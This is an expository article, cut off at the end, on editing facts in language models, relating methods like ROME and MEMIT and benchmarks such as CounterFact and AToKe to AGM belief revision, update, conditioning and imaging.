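# Editing facts in language models as rational belief revision

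## Fact editing and the theory of belief revision

Fact editing, also called knowledge editing or model editing, changes a trained language model's answer about one fact without retraining the whole model. A language model learns its facts from text written before a cutoff date, so it goes on naming a prime minister who has since left office, and it keeps any mistakes in that text. Training a new model for every such fact would cost far too much. Editing instead makes a small change aimed at the one fact, with the goal of leaving the rest unchanged.

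Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, especially something that contradicts what it already believes. The subject lies on the border of philosophy, logic and computer science. Its dominant theory dates from 1985 and grew out of work on databases, legal codes and the logic of conditional sentences.

Belief revision theory is relevant to fact editing because changing one belief can require changing others. Suppose a model believes, at least in the loose sense that it reliably answers accordingly, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, Paris is in France, the Eiffel Tower is in France, and Rome is in Italy. If someone edits it to believe that the Tower is in Rome, it should presumably stop placing the Tower in France but continue to place Paris there. Judging whether the edited model is right requires an account of which beliefs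 should change and which should stay, and belief revision theory is the most developed such account.

### What an edit changes

An edit request usually specifies a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and a new object $o^*$, such as Rome. Language models take text as input, so the editor writes a prompt $x$ that expresses the subject and relation, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and looks for a change to the model that makes it continue with "Rome". Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, also describe editing as replacing an undesired output for one prompt with a desired one, with any further requirements added to that. *CoME* (2025), which presents a method for editing many facts at once, uses the same scheme for $N$ triples with a single change to the model's parameters.

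A new object replaces the old one only if the relation allows a single object, such as the city where a building stands. A person can have several jobs, so it is not clear that an edit to someone's profession should remove anything. CounterFact, a widely used dataset of edits, includes a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession with "actor" as the one correct answer, though Hase and colleagues point out that a web search turns up 13 professions for him.

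The simplest way to edit a fact is to train the model a little more. The editor uses the prompt $x$ and the new answer $o^*$ as a training example and adjusts the weights $\theta$ (the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's behavior) in gradient steps that raise $p_\theta(o^* \mid x)$, the probability of the new answer given the prompt. Current methods often need no more than 20 to 40 steps. Other methods calculate new weights directly. ROME, from 2022, changes the weight matrix of one layer so that the subject's internal representation there leads to the new object, and its successor MEMIT spreads many such changes over several layers. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, leave the original weights unchanged and keep the edits in a separate memory, which the system consults whenever a question seems to fall under one of them.

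Weight edits are hard to undo, even though a request to reverse one looks like changing a table entry back. *SAKE* (2025), which proposes steering a model's internal activations instead, cites earlier experiments that edited facts from the new object back to the old one. These reverse edits failed to restore the original model and severely damaged its general performance.

### How researchers score an edit

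Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the answer of the original model to a prompt $x$, and $f_{\theta^*}(x)$ for the answer of the edited one. Four measures recur across the literature, each of them a percentage over a test set:

- Efficacy: $f_{\theta^*}(x) = o^*$. The edited model gives the new answer to the prompt that the editor used.
- Paraphrase generalization: $f_{\theta^*}(x') = o^*$ for every rewording $x'$ of that prompt, such as "Which city would you visit to see the Eiffel Tower?"
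- Locality: $f_{\theta^*}(z) = f_\theta(z)$ for every prompt $z$ on an unrelated matter. The country of Paris should come out as before.
- Portability: the edited model answers correctly about facts that follow from the new one. Asked for the Tower's country, it should now give Italy. Some researchers speak of the ripple effects of an edit and mean much the same.

Efficacy, locality and portability are not equally easy to define. The edit request contains the right answer for efficacy, and the old model supplies it for locality. For portability, someone has to work out what follows from the new fact. Both locality and portability also require sorting all other facts into those the edit should affect and those it should not. Editing papers named these two groups early on ("entailed" and "neutral" in work by Hase and co-authors in 2021, "in-scope" and "out-of-scope" in Mitchell's), but the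 names do not determine which facts belong in each group.

Portability is also where edited models have done worst. *SAKE* reports that several groups have found that models edited by existing methods often fail to carry a change through to its logical implications, and one of these groups found that in a realistic conversation an edited model can easily be led to express doubt about the new fact or return to the old one.

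Even efficacy is less certain than it once seemed. Yang, Sun and colleagues, in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested single edits on a benchmark they had aligned with widely used question-answering datasets and measured a success rate of 38.5 percent, where the earlier literature reported 96.8. They trace the gap to artificial test conditions, chiefly teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece, as no real user would, and checks only whether it predicts each next piece. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a worry about mechanism. An editing method looks for the smallest intervention that steers the output to a target, as does an adversarial attack, such as a tiny alteration to an image that fools a classifier. An edit found this way may well use a shortcut through the network that produces "Rome" without changing what the model represents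 about the Tower. If so, it could score perfectly on efficacy without changing the model's belief.

Almost all the tests turn a true answer into a false one, as the Tower example does, because true answers are easy to find in a capable model. Hase and colleagues object that such tests show little about how well a method corrects mistakes, and earlier work by Hase found that putting falsehoods into a model is easier than correcting its errors.

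### Belief sets and three ways to change them

The theory that might do the sorting is called AGM, after its founders Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it to two traditions. The first came from computer science, where programmers had to keep databases in order as new entries arrived. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979, which recorded the reasons for each belief, are part of this tradition. The second was philosophical and began in earnest with Isaac Levi's studies in the 1970s. Alchourrón and Makinson had been working on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on the link between belief change and "if" sentences, before the three published a paper together in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1985.

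AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which is a set of sentences $K$ that contains all its logical consequences. Formally, $K = Cn(K)$, where $Cn(A)$ is the set of logical consequences of a set of sentences $A$. The four sentences about the Tower, Paris and Rome form a belief base, a small set of explicit sentences from which the rest of the belief set follows. Their belief set also contains "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris or in Berlin" and infinitely many other sentences. No actual agent has beliefs like that, so Levi interpreted a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has drawn the conclusion. This is a natural reading when the question is what an edited model ought to answer.

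An agent can change a belief set $K$ in three ways. Expansion, $K + p = Cn(K \cup \{p\})$, adds a sentence $p$ and everything that follows from $K$ and $p$ together, and removes nothing. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes other beliefs where necessary to keep the set consistent.

Expansion is enough when the new belief doesn't conflict with the old ones. If the model learns that the Louvre is in Paris, it adds that sentence and its consequences, such as "The Louvre is in France." The Rome edit does create a conflict if the logic includes some ordinary geography: whatever is in a city is in that city's country, and nothing is in two cities or two countries at once. The old beliefs then contradict the new one, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Expansion would therefore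 leave an agent who believes every sentence, including that the Tower is in Tokyo.

Levi's remedy was to clear the ground first. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The agent first gives up the denial of the new sentence, and then adds the sentence to what remains. For the Tower, the agent must first stop believing "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome". That belief has two independent supports in the example. One is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The other is the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", since a Tower in Rome would then be in both Italy and France. The agent must therefore stop believing that the Tower is in Paris and also give up one member of the pair. Nearly everyone would give up the belief that the Tower is in France, but logic alone also allows an agent to keep that belief and stop believing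 that Rome is in Italy.

### The eight postulates for revision

AGM lists conditions, called the revision postulates, that any rational method of revision should meet, but it does not prescribe a single method. The first six postulates are basic and the last two are supplementary. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) compares a revision operation to a black box, because the postulates specify how it behaves but not how it is built. This is convenient for judging a neural network.

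| Postulate | Formal statement | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K * p = Cn(K * p)$ | The revised set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | $p \in K * p$ | After revision the agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ | The agent ends up with no belief beyond what the old beliefs and the new sentence together imply. |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ | If the new sentence does not conflict with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
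| Consistency | $K * p$ is consistent if $p$ is consistent | A new sentence that could be true never leaves the agent with a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If $p \leftrightarrow q$ is a logical truth, then $K * p = K * q$ | Two sentences with the same logical content lead to the same revised beliefs. |
| Superexpansion | $K * (p \wedge q) \subseteq (K * p) + q$ | Learning two things at once gives the agent no belief that revising by one and then adding the other would not give. |
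| Subexpansion | If $\neg q \notin K * p$, then $(K * p) + q \subseteq K * (p \wedge q)$ | If the second thing fits the beliefs revised by the first, learning both at once gives the agent everything that taking them in turn would give. |

In the Rome edit, Success requires the model to believe what the editor asked for, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Closure requires that if the model believes this and still believes that Rome is in Italy, it also believes that the Tower is in Italy and answers questions about countries accordingly. Consistency applies because the Tower could possibly be in Rome, so the model may not place it in Rome for one question and in Paris for the next, or in Italy and then in France. Extensionality requires the same beliefs to result however the request is worded, whether as "Rome is the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" or "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

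Inclusion and Vacuity do not constrain the result here. Vacuity applies only when the old beliefs are consistent with the new sentence, and these are not. Inclusion limits the result to what lies in $K + p$, but $K + p$ is contradictory and contains every sentence, so any result satisfies Inclusion. Both postulates do constrain the Louvre case, where Vacuity requires the model to keep all four old beliefs and Inclusion forbids it to conclude anything that does not follow from them and the new sentence, for instance that the Louvre is taller than the Tower.

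The postulates therefore do not guarantee locality. An agent can satisfy all eight even if it responds to every contradiction by discarding all of its earlier beliefs and keeping only the new sentence and what follows from it. After the Rome edit, this agent no longer believes that Paris is in France. Logicians call this procedure full meet revision, and no one recommends it. It violates the principle of minimal change, on which an agent should give up no more than the new information requires. The postulates enforce that principle strictly when there is no conflict and hardly at all when there is one. Since the standard tests of fact editing consist almost entirely of conflicts, the theory needs something more to determine which beliefs survive. AGM supplies a ranking of the agent's beliefs by how reluctant the agent would be to give them up.

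The postulates describe rational revision, so a person or model that violates them is not a counterexample to the theory. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, concludes that such revisions are simply irrational. The postulates themselves are still open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Success is the most controversial of the basic six, since a sensible agent may find some statements too implausible to accept from anyone. The postulates also cover only beliefs about the world as it was before the information arrived, so the revised set includes "The Tower is in Rome" but not "someone has informed me that the Tower is in Rome".

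### Degrees of belief

In AGM an agent either believes a sentence or does not, but much of what an edit should change is a matter of probability. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate and must then judge how likely the animal is to be venomous. The new fact neither implies venom nor excludes it, so under Inclusion and Vacuity the model believes neither that the animal is venomous nor that it is not, yet the probability surely ought to shift. Facts whose truth or probability depends on the edited fact are called downstream facts.

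Bayesian theories handle them with credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. The rule for learning is conditioning: rule out every possible world in which the new fact is false, and rescale the credences of the remaining worlds so that they again add up to 1. In symbols, the new credence in $q$ after learning $p$ is

$$P(q \mid p) = \frac{P(p \wedge q)}{P(p)}$$

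Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.98 that the Tower is in Paris and in France, 0.018 that it is in Rome and in Italy, and 0.002 that it is in Rome and in France (the model might be wrong about which country Rome is in). Conditioning on "The Tower is in Rome" removes the first possibility. The other two have a combined credence of 0.020, so Italy gets 0.018/0.020 = 0.9 and France gets 0.002/0.020 = 0.1. The credence that the Tower is in France therefore drops from 0.982 to 0.1.

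The answer depended entirely on the ratio of two tiny probabilities that had almost no influence on the model's behavior before the edit. If the two had been swapped, the rational model would now put the Tower in France, and its earlier answers about where the Tower stands would not have revealed the difference. If the model had given Rome a credence of exactly zero, the formula would have divided by zero and given no answer.

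Hase and colleagues use the Bayesian view as their standard for the usual reason that Bayesian agents can systematically outperform others at betting and other prediction games.

### How the two fields met

Researchers on editing used the language of belief almost from the start. Mitchell and colleagues opened their 2022 conference talk with the line "Neural networks contain many beliefs", then showed three language models, T5, BART and GPT-3, all naming Theresa May as the British prime minister after she had left office. De Cao and co-authors in 2021, and Mitchell's and Meng's groups in 2022, held that an edited model should take in the new fact and remain logically consistent. At least 17 more papers on editing followed in 2023.

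Hase and his co-authors, four computer scientists and the philosopher Thomas Hofweber, argued in 2024 that if editing aims for a model that accepts new information and stays consistent, it has the same aim as belief revision. Philosophers have worked on belief revision for decades without settling on one theory of which beliefs to give up. Editing therefore inherits their unsolved problems, and in the cases those problems affect, nobody can say what a successful edit would look like.

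Their example is a model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. This doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. Textbook cases of belief revision have the same structure. Almeida and Casals adapt one in which John is Portuguese by birth, Pedro comes from Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots, from which it follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. If we then learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil, we have to give up at least one of the beliefs about John's birthplace, Pedro's birthplace, or their being compatriots, but the sentences alone don't determine which.

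Hard cases seem to be common in practice. Hase and colleagues argue that any request of the form "it is not the case that X" produces one. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she might live in many other places, and there is little reason to pick one over another. An editor might object that real requests are seldom so contrived and that most have obvious consequences: if the Eiffel Tower is moved to Rome, it is in Italy. Triples are somewhat easier to handle, because they always supply a replacement for the belief they remove. But they too raise hard questions one step further out, such as who built the Tower in Rome and what now stands on the Champ de Mars.

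Hase and colleagues' June 2024 preprint lists 12 open problems. Eight of them are the dependence of rational conclusions on background beliefs, the many possible worlds that one edit leaves open, edits with unimaginable consequences, the lack of context in a request, the effort that coherence takes, the difficulty of labeling what follows from a fact, vague claims, and the need for tests aimed at a given model's actual errors. The other four are whether a language model is an agent or a simulator of many agents, whether it is an agent or a database, whether it has ever learned to revise beliefs, and where to find its credences. The abstract of the version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gives the number as 13, under the same three headings, but does not name the problems.

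The doubt about learning challenges the comparison between fact editing and belief revision. A few gradient steps on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome" continue the training that taught the model to predict the next word. That training used fixed text, and the later training on human judgments used fixed labels, so the model never had to take in a change in the world and work out the consequences. There is no obvious reason why a little more of the same training should produce a rational revision. There is some evidence on the other side from a 2024 experiment by Krasheninnikov and co-authors, in which models sometimes relied more during fine-tuning on the sources that had proved informative. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that models may already have some ability to revise beliefs rationally, which an editing method could use.

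## Deciding what an edit request means: a corrected error, a changed world or a supposition

The edit request "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" can mean three things. The editor may believe that the Tower has always been in Rome and that the model was wrong. The editor may be reporting that engineers have moved the Tower from Paris to Rome. Or the editor may know that the Tower is in Paris but want the model to suppose, for a story or a test, that it is in Rome.

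On every reading the Tower's city is Rome and its country is Italy. The readings disagree about much else.

| | The model was always wrong | Engineers moved the Tower | We suppose it had stood in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Probably still Gustave Eiffel's company, with less certainty | Eiffel's company | Open, since an Italian firm might have built a tower in Rome |
| Opening in 1889 | Doubtful, since the Tower supposedly opened for a world's fair in Paris | 1889, in Paris | Open, since the fair was in Paris |
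| Paris skyline before the edit | Never included the Tower | Included the Tower until the move | No Tower in the supposed history, though there is one in fact |

Treating the edit as a correction requires the most revision. If the Eiffel Tower was never in Paris, a great many photographs, guidebooks and histories are wrong, and the model has reason to doubt its other beliefs that came from them. If the Tower has moved, the model has to accept one strange event but can keep its beliefs about the past. A supposition should change no beliefs about the real world, so the model should answer "Paris" again once the supposition is dropped.

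### Revision and update

In the 1980s, database researchers ran into the difference between correcting an entry and recording a change in the world. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, give the example of a database that lists Table 7 in Office 1 when a new entry puts it in Office 2. The natural conclusion is that someone moved the table and that the old entry was true until then. In the early 1990s the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave the two cases separate theories. Revision, the subject of the AGM postulates, is for learning more about a world that has stayed the same, while update is for learning that the world has changed.

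Their best-known case, retold in *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021), involves a book and a magazine. We look into a dim room and see that one is on the floor and the other is on the table, but we can't tell which is which. We then tell a robot to put the book on the floor, which means doing nothing if the book is already there. Where is the magazine now?

An agent who revises concludes that the magazine is on the table. "The book is on the floor" is compatible with the old beliefs, so Vacuity requires the agent to keep all of them, including the belief that exactly one item is on the floor. This conclusion would be right if we had turned on the light and seen the book there. It is wrong after the robot's visit, because if the magazine was already on the floor, moving the book there would not have put the magazine on the table.

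An agent who updates considers each possibility separately. If the book was on the table and the magazine on the floor, the robot has moved the book and both are now on the floor. If the book was already on the floor, nothing has happened and the magazine is still on the table. The agent therefore has no view about where the magazine is, and has given up the belief that exactly one item is on the floor, even though the new sentence did not contradict it.

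To put this formally, write $[K]$ for the set of possible worlds in which everything in the belief set $K$ is true, and $[p]$ for the worlds in which $p$ is true. Revision uses a single ranking $\leq_K$ of all worlds by how plausible they are to an agent with beliefs $K$, and picks the best worlds in which $p$ is true:

$$[K * p] = \min([p], \leq_K)$$

Update, written $K \diamond p$, uses a separate ranking $\leq_w$ for every world $w$ that the agent considers possible. Each ranking orders the other worlds by how close they are to $w$, with $w$ itself strictly first. The agent moves from each $w$ to the closest worlds where $p$ is true and pools the results:

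$$[K \diamond p] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min([p], \leq_w)$$

Most of the AGM postulates hold for update too. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, compares the two lists and finds that Closure, Success, Inclusion, Consistency, Extensionality and Superexpansion apply to both, as long as the initial beliefs are consistent. The differences are these:

- Vacuity shrinks to a weaker rule: if $p \in K$, then $K \diamond p = K$. An agent who already believes the new sentence changes nothing, but an agent with no view on it may lose old beliefs.
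- Subexpansion holds, in the stronger of Katsuno and Mendelzon's two versions of update, only when $K$ is complete, meaning that it contains either $q$ or $\neg q$ for every sentence $q$. The weaker version replaces it with two milder rules.
- Update has a disjunction rule: $(K_1 \vee K_2) \diamond p$ is equivalent to $(K_1 \diamond p) \vee (K_2 \diamond p)$. An agent who hesitates between two accounts of the world updates each one separately and believes what the results have in common.
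- Revising contradictory beliefs by a consistent sentence restores consistency, whereas updating them leaves the contradiction in place.

A sensible revision and a sensible update give the same results for the four beliefs about the Tower, Paris and Rome: the Tower is in Rome and in Italy, Paris is in France, and Rome is in Italy. The results differ only for questions about the past or about a belief like "exactly one of them is on the floor", which described the old state of the world rather than a lasting truth. The usual editing tests include neither kind of question, so they cannot distinguish a model that has revised from one that has updated.

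The update postulates also allow operators that their inventors did not intend. Aravanis shows that some of these operators give the same strange answer as revision. The postulates require each world to come first in its own ranking but place almost no limits on the order of the rest. Starting from the world with the magazine on the floor, a ranking may therefore put "book on the floor, magazine on the table" ahead of "both on the floor", so the update moves the magazine to the table. Aravanis rules this out with a further postulate, adapted from work by Rohit Parikh, that making $p$ true in a world must not change the parts of that world that $p$ is not about. This is much the same requirement as locality in fact editing, applied inside each possible world.

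Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) raise a different kind of objection in *Reasoning about Action and Change*. The postulates guarantee a consistent result whenever the old beliefs and the new sentence are each consistent, so any change counts as possible. But some changes are impossible, such as a dead person becoming alive, and in those cases it may be better for the update to fail. They also report Herzig and Rifi's result that operators satisfying the postulates cannot properly handle "either this or that" information.

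### Conditioning and imaging

The same split appears with degrees of belief. Suppose we give each arrangement of the book and the magazine a credence of 1/2. Conditioning on "the book is on the floor" rules out the world with the book on the table and raises the credence of the other from 1/2 to 1. We become certain that the magazine is on the table, as an agent who revises would.

The philosopher David Lewis described an alternative called imaging in 1976. Imaging discards no probability. Each world in which $p$ is false hands its whole probability to the nearest world in which $p$ is true, and each world in which $p$ is already true keeps what it has. If $w'^{\,p}$ stands for the world nearest to $w'$ in which $p$ is true, the new credence in a world $w$ where $p$ is true is

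$$P_p(w) = \sum_{w' :\; w'^{\,p} = w} P(w')$$

and every world where $p$ is false gets zero. In the room, the world with the book on the table and the magazine on the floor passes its half to the world with both on the floor. The world with the magazine on the table keeps its half. The magazine is therefore on the table with credence one half, which agrees with update.

Imaging also gives a different answer about the Tower. The earlier example started with credences of 0.98 for Paris, 0.018 for Rome in Italy and 0.002 for Rome in France, and conditioning gave Italy 0.9. Assume that Rome is in Italy in all the worlds that make up the 0.98. In the nearest Rome-world to each of these, the Tower has a different location but the map of Europe is the same, so the 0.98 goes to Italy. Italy ends with 0.998 and France with 0.002. This result depends on which worlds count as similar, and someone has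 to decide that because an edit request doesn't specify it.

Unlike conditioning, imaging works even when the old credence in $p$ was zero. Rens and Meyer (2018), in *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging*, define a version for cases where several worlds are equally near, in which each gets an equal share of the probability being moved. They also note that it is unsettled whether imaging is a form of revision or of update. Gärdenfors called it a general method of revision because it can handle information that contradicts current beliefs. Katsuno and Mendelzon treated it as the probabilistic form of update, and Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues likewise describe update as imaging with rankings in place of numbers. Lewis took no side. The example of the book and the magazine supports classing imaging as update, because the answer imaging gives from a credence of zero may still be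 wrong for a discovery about an unchanged world.

### Supposing that the Tower is in Rome

People suppose things in two ways, and English marks the difference in the verb. "If Eiffel's company did not build the Tower, another company did" is an indicative conditional. It is clearly true, because the Tower is there and somebody must have built it. "If Eiffel's company had not built the Tower, another company would have" is a counterfactual conditional. It is doubtful, because Paris might then have had no Tower.

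Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s that two people who disagree about "If $p$, will $q$?" and are unsure of $p$ are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about $q$ on that basis. This idea became the Ramsey test, by which you accept "if $p$, then $q$" just when you would believe $q$ after changing your beliefs to include $p$. The test ties supposition to belief change, but different conditionals call for different kinds of change. Revision suits indicative conditionals, where we treat $p$ as a discovery about the actual world. Update, or imaging, suits counterfactuals, where we start from the world as we take it to be and change it just enough to make $p$ true.

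The two kinds of supposition give opposite answers about whether guidebooks place the Tower correctly. If the Tower is in Rome, the guidebooks that list it under Paris are wrong, but if it were in Rome, they would list it under Rome. An editor who asks for a supposition therefore still has to choose which kind.

Bonanno turns the Ramsey test into a definition that covers both theories. After revision or update by $p$, an agent believes $q$ exactly when it already believed the conditional "if $p$, then $q$", which means that for every world it considered possible, $q$ is true in all the closest worlds where $p$ is true. Both the AGM and the Katsuno–Mendelzon functions fit this definition, though revision needs stronger versions of two conditions on closeness. Bonanno argues that this casts doubt on the usual view that the theories describe how an agent responds to new information, since both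 may describe only what it supposes. An editor therefore can't use either set of postulates to tell whether a model has come to believe that the Tower is in Rome or is only reasoning as if it were.

### Why postulates need a scenario

In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern object to how the whole field works. Theorists write down postulates, justify each in a sentence or two of English, and prove theorems about them. Friedman and Halpern argue that nobody can judge a postulate without a description of the situation it is for, including what it means for the agent to believe something and what status the new information has. They test this on two postulates that another theorist, Hans Rott, had called "beyond controversy".

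The Success postulate requires an agent to believe any new information after revising. Suppose a scientist who thinks that heavy things fall faster drops a heavy book and a light one from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one trial. If "new information" means whatever she observes, Success is false of her. If it means what she has decided to accept, Success is true, but it leaves out how she decided. Friedman and Halpern describe two coherent scenarios. In the first, observations come from reliable sensors and the agent knows they are true. Success then holds, but the agent can never learn a sentence and later its denial, because both cannot be true of the same unchanged world. In the second, an observation competes with existing beliefs and sometimes loses. Researchers who edit facts in models tend to mix the two. They require Success,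 as if the request were certain, but they also run experiments that move the Eiffel Tower to Rome and then back to Paris, which the first scenario rules out.

The other postulate is that learning what you already believe changes nothing, so $K * p = K$ whenever $p \in K$. Suppose a model believes the Tower is in Paris and would say that if it is in Italy, it is in Rome. A trustworthy source then tells the model that the Tower is not in Rome. The model already believed that, so under the postulate nothing changes. Yet the model should surely drop the conditional, and if it later learns that the Tower is in Italy, it should not infer that the Tower is in Rome. Being told something can strengthen a belief one already holds, and a plain set of sentences cannot record this. Friedman and Halpern connect the postulate with Gärdenfors's theorem that, except in trivial cases, the Ramsey test and the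 AGM postulates cannot both hold once the belief set includes conditionals.

In an example from Bonanno, an agent believes that the lights in rooms A and B are either both on or both off, and then learns that the light in B is on. If this comes from a camera in room B and nobody has entered either room, the agent should conclude that the light in A is on. If the agent has instead watched a robot walk into B, where a motion sensor switches on the light, it should draw no conclusion about A. The old beliefs and the new sentence are the same in both cases, so no function of these alone could give both answers.

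In their work on dynamic systems, Friedman and Halpern also point out that revision requires static sentences and allows the world to change, although it is commonly described as a theory for static worlds. "The Tower is in Paris" can be true one year and false the next, but the truth value of "The Tower was in Paris in 2020" cannot change. They show that once every sentence is dated, a system that performed update meets every condition for revision except the requirement that the agent be able to rank all possibilities against one another.

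Dates remove the conflict between the two theories. "The Tower is in Rome in 2026" does not contradict "The Tower was in Paris in 2020", so a model with dated beliefs can accept the first and keep the second. Dates alone don't give the cause of a change, though. Friedman and Halpern find that update, as Katsuno and Mendelzon define it, explains what the agent learns by assuming that changes happened as recently as possible. Like revision, it also assumes that a report carries no information beyond its own content. Their counterexample is a trekker in Nepal who somehow observes that it is raining in Boston, and who has probably also learned that Nepal has cable television. A report that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would also imply a great deal more, such as that an extraordinary engineering project had taken place.

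### What a bare request leaves out

The triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) includes no date, source or cause. Sometimes the relation is enough to show what kind of edit is meant. A new head of government nearly always means the world has changed. A new birthplace can only be a correction, because nobody's birthplace changes, and the same is true of an edit that changes a dead person's status to alive. An edit to a building's city is harder to interpret, since buildings rarely move, but a model is also unlikely to be wrong about a tower this famous.

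A rational agent given only the bare triple would divide its credence between the readings. If it gives probability $r$ to the claim that the Tower was always in Rome and $1 - r$ to the claim that someone moved it recently, its credence that the Tower stood in Paris in 2020 should be $1 - r$. For the Tower, the model's old evidence should lower $r$, because a recent move leaves all that evidence true. An editor who means something else has to say so in the request, for instance by giving the year or describing an event that fixes what stays true. Naming a source would instead help the model decide whether to believe the request at all.

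The requests in datasets of deliberately false edits, such as CounterFact, are neither corrections, because the old answer was right, nor reports of a change, because nothing has happened. A person reading "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in such a dataset would take it as a supposition, but the tests check whether the edited model treats it as a belief. None of the prompts contains a word like "suppose", and none gives the model a chance to answer outside the supposition.

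A tester can still fairly ask for the Tower's city and country, because the answers are the same under every reading. Its builder and opening date are not fair questions, because the answers depend on the reading. If an edited model answers that Eiffel's company built it for the Paris fair of 1889, a tester might count this as good locality or as a failure to follow the edit through, and the request gives no grounds for either verdict.

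### Keeping the past

*History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) brought the distinction between correcting an error and updating an outdated fact into language model editing, and criticized earlier methods for overwriting the old answer in both cases. Its benchmark, AToKe, gives every fact a start and an end date, so a request is roughly "Obama was president from 2009 to 2017, then Trump from 2017 to 2021." Yin and colleagues took chains of such facts from YAGO, a knowledge base built largely on Wikipedia, and kept the 8,820 for which the open model GPT-J could recall at least one fact. They then edited the model from the latest fact it knew to the next one. Each chain ends with an invented fact in the near future, so that the benchmark doesn't run out of new facts. These are deliberately false edits too, but the dates make it clear that the request describes a change.

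After the edits, the models usually gave the new fact correctly but rarely the old one. GPT-J edited with ROME correctly answered 99.99 percent of dated questions about the new fact and 2.41 percent of those about the old one. With MEMIT, the figures were 99.66 and 2.22 percent. Yin and colleagues had included dates in the editing prompts, so missing context cannot fully explain the loss. The methods do nothing to preserve the old answer for the earlier period.

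METO, the proposed remedy, edits the old and new facts into the model together, each with its dates, and trains the model to produce the dates as well. With METO, ROME's score on the old facts rose to 20.25 percent, while its score on the new facts barely fell. About four in five of the old facts were still missing, even though METO had explicitly put them back. MEMIT's score on the old facts reached 30.31 percent, but its score on the new facts fell to 86.40 percent.

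More recent models have the same problem. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a benchmark from real events between January 2024 and October 2025 and tested three models whose training data ended before 2024. They ran the editing methods on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, along with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and retrieval, which puts relevant documents into the prompt without changing the weights. The table gives that model's percentage of correct answers on questions about the time before 2024 and about a single later date.

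| Method | Before 2024 | A date in 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.95 | 11.31 |
| ROME | 10.81 | 2.92 |
| MEMIT | 25.23 | 7.99 |
| WISE | 46.85 | 11.11 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.14 | 71.15 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.81 | 80.31 |
| Chronos | 50.45 | 92.40 |

ROME and MEMIT damaged the model's knowledge of the past without teaching it the new facts. WISE, which writes its edits into a separate copy of some of the weights, preserved the old knowledge but showed no measurable learning of new facts. The scores in the middle column all fit a test of 111 questions, so WISE's apparent gain over the unedited model is one answer. Fine-tuning taught the model most of the new facts but lowered its score on the old ones by about a quarter. ROME did much worse on new facts here than on AToKe, possibly because the editing methods faced a stream of many real events, whereas AToKe scored each edit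 separately. Liu and colleagues tested three models, all from 2024.

The result for retrieval is the most surprising, because retrieval changes no weights and so cannot have erased any knowledge. GPT-4o scored 61.26 on the past by itself and 9.91 with retrieved documents in its prompt, presumably because it answered from those recent documents instead of from what it knew. Chronos, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, prompts the model to recall relevant earlier events and arranges these with the retrieved ones on a timeline before it answers. With Chronos, GPT-4o scored 63.96 on the past, but only 6.31 when the researchers removed the recall step.

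## Deciding what counts as the model's beliefs

Revision and update both start from a body of beliefs and change it. To apply either theory to a language model, an editor has to know what is in that body. To call the result rational or irrational, the editor also has to know whether the model has beliefs at all.

### Whether a model has beliefs

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether an incoherent language model is irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, or arational, like a toaster, to which no standard of rationality applies. If it is arational, an edited model that places the Eiffel Tower in both Rome and France inconveniences its users but violates no norm of rationality.

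Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a purely pretrained model generally has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who only imagines it is not. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text, its internal states are good or bad only insofar as they help with prediction. The model may well form an accurate picture of the world, since that usually helps, but a simpler, false picture would be better by this standard if it predicted the text better. The model also has no obligation to be consistent, because the text it learns from contradicts itself.

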